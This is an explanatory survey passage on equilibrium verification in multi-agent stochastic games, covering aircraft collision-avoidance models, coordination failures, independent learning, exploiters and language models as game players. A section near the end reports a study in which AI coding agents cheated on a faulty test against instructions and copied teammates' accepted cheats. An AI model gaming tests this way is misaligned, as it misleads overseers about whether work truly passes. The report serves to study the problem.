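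Equilibria need a different method. In *Finite-horizon Equilibria for Neuro-symbolic Concurrent Stochastic Games*, Yan, Santos and colleagues (2022) start from one exact state and fix the number of steps. The agents have finitely many actions and chance has finitely many outcomes, so the game can reach only finitely many states in that time. Their program lists all these states and runs the network on each one to find the percept. Any kind of network will work, because the program needs only its output. If the number of steps is unlimited, even the question of whether such a system can reach a target is undecidable, including when nothing is random.

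However, the result applies only to that starting state. An equilibrium computed for aircraft 500 feet apart doesn't prove anything about aircraft 501 feet apart, so this method doesn't solve the problem of measurement errors.

Yan and colleagues applied it to two aircraft on a possible collision course. Each has a warning system of nine neural networks, one for each piece of advice the system may have given last. Every second, the system takes the relative altitude, the two climb rates and the time until the aircraft lose horizontal separation, and recommends one of nine actions, such as "do not climb". The pilot then chooses one of two accelerations that fit the advice, or does not accelerate. The model also records each pilot's trust in the system on a scale from 1 to 4. Trust tends to rise when the pilot follows the advice and fall otherwise.

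A near mid-air collision means that the aircraft are within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. In equilibrium, they reach a safe vertical distance sooner than in a worst-case analysis, which treats the other pilot as someone trying to cause a collision. In a version where the pilots also care about fuel and trust, the results depend on how much time they have:

| Time until horizontal separation is lost | Vertical distance | How often pilots ignore the advice | States, trust changes predictable | States, trust changes uncertain |
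|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 82 feet | never | 100 | 251 |
| 3 seconds | 123 feet | never | 836 | 3,174 |
| 4 seconds | 199 feet | 20–25% | 6,997 | 36,639 |

With two seconds left, the pilots can't get 100 feet apart even if both cooperate. With four seconds they have more than enough time, and in equilibrium they sometimes ignore the advice to save fuel. Each extra second multiplies the number of states by about 8 to 13. The largest model, which covers four seconds of flight, took 25 minutes to build.

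As in the two-round game, PRISM-games can miss the best total because it chooses an equilibrium separately in each state. Yan and colleagues prove that the shortfall can be arbitrarily large. Their proof uses a game with a later state whose equilibria are worth (0, 8), (0, 1.6) and (5, 2) to the two players. The program picks (0, 8) for its total of 8. But player 1 would get nothing in that state, so player 1 takes another path, where it gets 1 and player 2 can lose an arbitrarily large amount. If the program had picked (5, 2), player 1 would have gone to that state, and the total would have been 7.

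Yan and colleagues improve an equilibrium step by step. Their program starts with any subgame-perfect equilibrium, picks one history, and searches for better choices along it, keeping everything else fixed. The total payoff can only rise, and the profile remains an equilibrium. In a test with two cars, two parking spaces and six moves, choosing state by state sent one car to collect a bonus, which left it too little time to park. The improved correlated equilibrium had a higher total payoff, and both cars parked.

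In both models, the agents choose their actions as if they knew the complete true state. The network affects which actions are available, but a strategy can still depend on the other aircraft's exact climb rate. A real agent may know only its network's output. Yan, Santos and colleagues (2023), in *Partially Observable Stochastic Games with Neural Perception Mechanisms*, drop this assumption for one of two agents. That agent sees only the network's output and has to track how likely each possible state is, while the other agent knows everything. They used this model to analyze encounters between a vehicle and a pedestrian, and between a pursuer and an evader.

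## Will separately built or trained agents play the verified equilibrium?

Two manufacturers can each install a verified equilibrium strategy and still have their agents fail together, because a game may have several equilibria and the two strategies may come from different ones. One example is the radio channel that Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe, but without the deadline. As before, each of two users can transmit once, and if they transmit at the same time, each succeeds with probability $q$.

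In each of the two welfare equilibria, one user transmits first while the other waits, and both succeed with probability 1. But suppose each manufacturer picks one of the two without asking the other:

| Success probabilities of users 1 and 2 | User 2 transmits first | User 2 waits for user 1 |
|---|---|---|
| User 1 transmits first | $q$, $q$ | 1, 1 |
| User 1 waits for user 2 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

If both users go first, their messages collide, and if both wait for the other to go first, neither message is ever sent. With $q = 1/2$ and manufacturers who choose between the two equilibria at random, each user's average probability of success is only 0.625, even though the model checker was right about both equilibria.

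In two-player zero-sum games, any optimal strategy for player 1 forms an equilibrium with any optimal strategy for player 2, and all these equilibria have the same value. Agents built separately will therefore play an equilibrium as long as each uses an optimal strategy. When the players' goals aren't opposed, a strategy may only work with the partner it was computed for.

Two companies can choose different equilibria even if they use the same software. PRISM-games breaks ties in favor of the player listed first, so if each company listed its own robot first, both robots on the grid would get the same role. With a tight deadline, both would then take the diagonal or both would go around.

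### Agreeing on an equilibrium

The manufacturers could adopt a convention, such as "the user with the lower serial number transmits first". Each device then needs the other's number, and every manufacturer has to apply the same rule, including to devices it has already sold.

They could also use a shared signal, but then they have to agree on what it means. Kwiatkowska and colleagues define a correlated profile as a distribution over signals together with a function for each player that turns its signal into an action. Suppose the three cars at the intersection all see the same fair coin, but each manufacturer has programmed its car to proceed on heads. On heads all three cars crash, and on tails they all yield. Their expected payoffs are −505, −505 and −55, instead of the 0 that each would get if the manufacturers had agreed on what heads and tails mean.

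A single company could supply both controllers, but two identical copies of a deterministic controller do the same thing in the same situation, so on the radio channel their transmissions would collide or both would wait forever. Someone has to give them different roles at installation, and later updates must keep those roles compatible.

Each radio user can also pick one of the next $k$ steps at random and transmit then, which requires no agreement. The other user can transmit only once, so the probability that it transmits in the same step is at most $1/k$. For $q = 1/2$, this strategy secures the guaranteed value of $1 - 1/(2k)$ from before. With $k = 100$, that value is 0.995 and the average wait is about 50 steps. In other games, players can lose much more by doing without an agreement. In the stag hunt, for example, player 1 can guarantee itself only 2 instead of 6.

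### What independently trained agents learn

Agents may also learn their strategies instead of receiving them from a model checker. In *decentralised learning*, each agent adjusts its strategy using only its own observations and rewards.

When a one-shot game is played repeatedly, an agent's *regret* is how much more it would have earned by always playing the single action that was best in hindsight. If every agent's average regret tends to zero, the agents' average joint behavior approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which no agent gains by opting out before it hears its recommendation.

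Jin, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *V-Learning*, found a way to reach such equilibria in stochastic games with a fixed number of steps $H$. For every state $s$ and step $h$, each agent keeps an estimate $V_h(s)$ of the reward it can still collect. On its $t$-th visit, the agent receives a reward $r$, moves to a state $s'$ and updates the estimate, up to a fixed maximum:

$$V_h(s) \leftarrow (1-\alpha_t)\,V_h(s) + \alpha_t\,\big(r + V_{h+1}(s') + \beta_t\big), \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{H+1}{H+t}.$$

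The bonus $\beta_t$ encourages the agent to explore states it has rarely visited. A separate learning rule for each state and step then adjusts the action probabilities. The agents never need to see each other's actions.

In a game with $S$ states, $H$ steps per episode and at most $A$ actions per agent, the agents need roughly $H^5SA/\varepsilon^2$ training episodes to learn an ε-approximate coarse correlated equilibrium. This number grows with $A$ rather than with the number of joint actions, which is ten billion for ten agents with ten actions each. Learning a correlated equilibrium requires a different learning rule and takes about $A$ times as many episodes. Jin and colleagues prove convergence to a Nash equilibrium only for two-player zero-sum games.

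To play the equilibrium, the agents pick a random training episode. At each step, they randomly select an earlier visit to the current state and act as they would have acted then. They all have to select the same visits, so someone must send them a shared random seed before they start. The resulting behavior depends on the time step and the states visited so far. The theorem doesn't cover the strategies that the agents have when training ends, so a manufacturer who deploys those can't rely on it.

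The shared seed is hard to avoid. Foster, Golowich and Kakade (2023), in *Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games*, prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can make every agent's regret vanish in all stochastic games, unless PPAD-hard problems can be solved in polynomial time. This holds even if one program knows the game and controls all the agents. If the agents' regret did vanish, their average behavior would be a mixture of a small number of independent strategy profiles. The proof extracts a Nash equilibrium of a one-shot game from such a mixture, and finding such an equilibrium is PPAD-hard.

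Agents can learn without a shared seed, but more slowly. *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games* (Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar, 2026) gives an algorithm whose error after $T$ episodes is at most proportional to $T^{-3/(3H+1)}$, if each agent learns the exact values of its actions after every episode. With $H = 10$, halving this bound takes about 1,300 times as many episodes. The algorithm still learns only a coarse correlated equilibrium.

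Independent learners reach Nash equilibria in some special classes of games. *Fully Online Decentralized Learning in Stochastic Games with Unknown Independent Chains* (2026) cites results for two-player zero-sum games and for certain *Markov potential games*. In a potential game, a single function rises whenever an agent improves its own result, so the agents in effect share an objective. Robots that share one reward are the simplest example. Outside these classes, recent algorithms still target weaker equilibria. *Decentralized MARL for Coarse Correlated Equilibrium in Aggregative Markov Games* (2026) extends V-learning to agents that affect each other only through a total, such as the amount of traffic, and leaves Nash equilibria to future work.

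### What happens to a guarantee proved for Nash play

A property that holds in every Nash equilibrium may fail in a coarse correlated equilibrium. Suppose robot 1 must meet robot 2 in the left or right aisle to hand over a package. If they meet, robot 1 gets 2 and robot 2 gets 1. If they don't, both get 0. In the right aisle, robot 1 can also switch off its safety scanner, which always lowers its payoff by 1. Robot 1 therefore never switches off the scanner in a Nash equilibrium, and a verifier could prove this.

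Now suppose the robots meet in the left aisle half the time and in the right aisle half the time, and robot 1's scanner is off on half of its trips to the right aisle. Robot 1 gets 1.75 on average. If it opted out and always went to the same aisle, it would meet robot 2 only half the time and get at most 1. Robot 2 would also lose by opting out, so this is a coarse correlated equilibrium, even though the scanner is off on a quarter of all trips. In the worst coarse correlated equilibrium, the scanner is off on two thirds of trips.

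*Regret Minimization in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (2013) gives a similar example. In *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy*, Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues (2026) construct learning algorithms with vanishing regret that end up using *only* actions that are always worse than some alternative. They designed the algorithms to show that this can happen, so the result doesn't mean that ordinary training behaves this way.

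Correlated equilibria exclude such actions, because an agent that receives a bad recommendation can refuse it. But Piliouras and colleagues show that learning agents' strategies may keep changing chaotically even when their average behavior approaches a correlated equilibrium. In that case, a guarantee about the average is of little use for predicting what the agents will do on a particular day.

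Each agent's average payoff is still at least its guaranteed value, as in every exact coarse correlated equilibrium. A designer who expects agents to learn independently should check any other property in every coarse correlated equilibrium, not just in every Nash equilibrium. In a one-shot game this check is a linear program, and solving it gives the two thirds in the scanner example.

### Estimating the gain from deviating

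In a small model, solving an MDP gives an agent's exact gain from deviating, but this is impossible when the strategies are neural networks in an environment with too many states to list. Researchers instead freeze the other agents' strategies and train a new one, called an *exploiter*, to earn as much as possible against them. If they train several exploiters $\sigma_1, \dots, \sigma_m$ for agent $i$, the estimated gain is

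$$\hat g_i = \max_k\, \mathbb{E}^{\sigma^*_{-i},\,\sigma_k}(X_i) - \mathbb{E}^{\sigma^*}(X_i).$$

The true gain is the supremum over all strategies, so it is at least $\hat g_i$. If an exploiter gains a lot, that proves the profile isn't close to a Nash equilibrium, but if it gains nothing, the profile may still be far from one, because the exploiter may have been trained badly.

Exploiters often beat the agents they are trained against. In *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020), an exploiter learned to exploit an agent based on AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games. In *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), exploiters won more than half their games against the strategies from every method tested. Against agents that had learned independently, they won 96% of games when playing one side and 91% when playing the other. In *Beyond Reasoning* (2025), an exploiter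 for the bluffing game Liar's Poker won about 1 unit per round against an early version of an agent and about 0.25 against later versions. The later versions may be harder to beat, but a better exploiter might still find a weakness.

*Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026) reduces this risk by training three exploiters with different methods, using the best of them, and averaging the payoffs over 1,000 episodes. This average can also be wrong because the sample may miss rare events. A deviation that wins 1,000 points once in 10,000 episodes is worth an average of 0.1 points per episode, but there is about a 90% chance that 1,000 episodes contain no such win.

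Training agents to imitate a verified equilibrium doesn't avoid the problem either. In the two-round game from before, the players choose C and then E, and they threaten to play D if someone deviates in the first round. Nobody deviates, so the training data never show the threat being carried out. An agent could imitate the data perfectly and still play E after a deviation, and the other player would then gain 1 by deviating. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) shows that small imitation errors have a limited effect on the agents' payoffs when everyone follows the imitated strategies. But even calculating the smallest gain from deviating that is compatible with a given error is intractable in general.

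### Language models as players

Language models can often explain what a Nash equilibrium is, but they may not play one. *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) tested six models on a version of matching pennies. The row player picks Top or Bottom, and the column player picks Left or Right. The row player wants a match, which is either Top and Left or Bottom and Right, and the column player wants to avoid one. The player who gets what it wants earns $2u$ and the other earns $u$, except that the row player earns $ku$ for Top and Left.

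In equilibrium, the row player chooses Top with probability 1/2 for every $k$, because this keeps the column player indifferent. The column player chooses Left with probability $1/k$. Foster asked each model for hundreds of decisions per payoff setting, each in a fresh conversation. With $k = 8$, all six models chose Top between 95% and 99.7% of the time when they reasoned before answering. In an earlier experiment, 96% of human players also chose Top.

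This is easy to exploit. Against a row player that always chooses Top, the column player can choose Right and earn $2u$ instead of its equilibrium payoff of $1.5u$. The row player then gets $u$ instead of $1.875u$. Many of the models' answers contained the correct equilibrium probabilities, followed by an argument for choosing one particular action.

Foster also told the models which probabilities to use, from 1% to 99%. When the probabilities were unequal, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash always chose the more likely action, and the other four almost always did. In hide-or-run, a runner that always chooses the more likely action would hide forever if told to run with probability 1% in each round, and a patient opponent would never have to throw.

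A tool that supplies random numbers largely fixes this problem. With it, every model's average error fell from 15–19 percentage points to 3 or less. In the game itself, however, the models could ignore the tool. Gemma 4 used it in 98% of decisions when $k = 2$ but in only 7% when $k$ was 4 or 8. Even with the tool available, an opponent could gain 4% to 14% over its equilibrium payoff against four of the models. Foster found no statistically significant gain against Claude Haiku 5.5 or GPT-6 Luna. An engineer who wants a language model to play a randomised strategy should therefore have ordinary software draw the action.

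When Foster showed the models their previous choices and told them to choose each action half the time, five of the six switched in 80% to 99% of consecutive decisions, compared with half for a fair coin. An opponent could predict most of these models' moves by guessing that they would switch.

Copies of the same model don't always coordinate well either. *When Agents Lie* (2026) reports the payoffs of groups of identical models in several repeated games, including a weakest-link game, in which the group's result depends on its lowest contribution. Such games usually have many equilibria, because nobody wants to contribute more than the others. Copies of Claude Opus 4.6 always got 5, while copies of Llama-4-Maverick averaged 2.44 and copies of GPT-5.2 averaged 0.62. A low payoff doesn't show how far a group was from equilibrium, since a group can also be stuck in a bad equilibrium.

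*Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) argues more optimistically that agents eventually approach a Nash equilibrium in infinitely repeated games if they predict their opponents from past play and respond well to those predictions. Foster's results cast doubt on whether current models respond this way when the equilibrium requires randomising. The theorem also covers only the path that play actually takes, and convergence may take too long to help two cars at an intersection. None of these experiments involved a state that changes with the players' actions, so they don't show how far language models would be from equilibrium in a typical stochastic game.

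### Agents that change when they see what others do

An agent that behaves well alone may behave differently in a group. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems in which one test was faulty. An agent could pass that test only by cheating, which the instructions forbade. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of earlier submissions. Among those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

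Labeling the acceptance as reversed by an audit reduced the share of agents that copied the cheat from 96% to 68%. Warnings from honest teammates helped more. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. The models also differed. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

Vaid's results show that an engineer who estimates an agent's strategy from tests of that agent alone can underestimate cheating. Such tests suggest that about one agent in a team of 16 will cheat, but one accepted cheat can lead nearly all the others to follow. The engineer therefore also has to test histories in which other agents misbehave, and include the shared record in the model's states. However, Vaid didn't compare the agents' behavior with an equilibrium, and in most of the experiments a researcher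 had planted the first cheat.

### When the model has the wrong goals

Even agents that respond perfectly to their incentives may not play the verified equilibrium if the designer has misjudged those incentives. If the model's prediction of each agent's value is off by at most $\eta$ for every strategy profile, then an equilibrium of the model is a $2\eta$-equilibrium of the real system, by the same argument as for errors in the transition probabilities. If instead the reward at each step is off by up to $\eta$, the error in value can reach $T\eta$ over $T$ steps.

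An equilibrium in which every agent would lose by switching remains an equilibrium even if the payoffs are slightly wrong. When cars 1 and 3 proceed and car 2 yields, each car would lose at least 10 by changing its action, so this remains an equilibrium as long as no payoff in the table is wrong by more than 5.

Kwiatkowska and colleagues give an example of a larger error. To represent a reckless driver, they change car 2's payoff when all three cars proceed from −1000 to −4.5. Car 2 gets −5 for yielding, so it now prefers to crash, and the original equilibrium no longer holds. In the new welfare-optimal Nash equilibrium, car 2 proceeds and the others yield. If cars 1 and 3 still follow the original equilibrium, car 2 gains 0.5 by proceeding, while car 1 gets −1000 and car 3 gets −100.

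A mistake about what an agent is trying to achieve can have a similar effect. On the radio channel, suppose user 2 wants to be among the first to transmit, not just to get its message through, so it transmits immediately. If user 1 follows the equilibrium in which it goes first, they collide, and each message gets through with probability $q$ instead of 1. If user 1 had waited for user 2, both messages would still get through. The two equilibria looked equally good in the original model, but only the one in which user 2 goes first is safe against this mistake.

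A designer could try to infer the agents' goals from their behavior, but Piliouras and colleagues point out that an agent's choices can't reveal any part of its payoff that depends only on what the other agents do, because that part doesn't affect its incentives. Adding such an amount to the payoff leaves the set of equilibria the same, but it may change which one the welfare rule selects.

Suppose car 1 gets an extra 20 points whenever car 2 proceeds. This raises the total payoff of the equilibrium in which only car 2 proceeds from −5 to 15, so that equilibrium replaces the one with a total of 5 as the welfare equilibrium. Two manufacturers could study the same traffic data, explain every move equally well, and disagree about these 20 points. If the manufacturer of cars 1 and 3 leaves them out and the manufacturer of car 2 includes them, each programs its cars to proceed, and all three crash.
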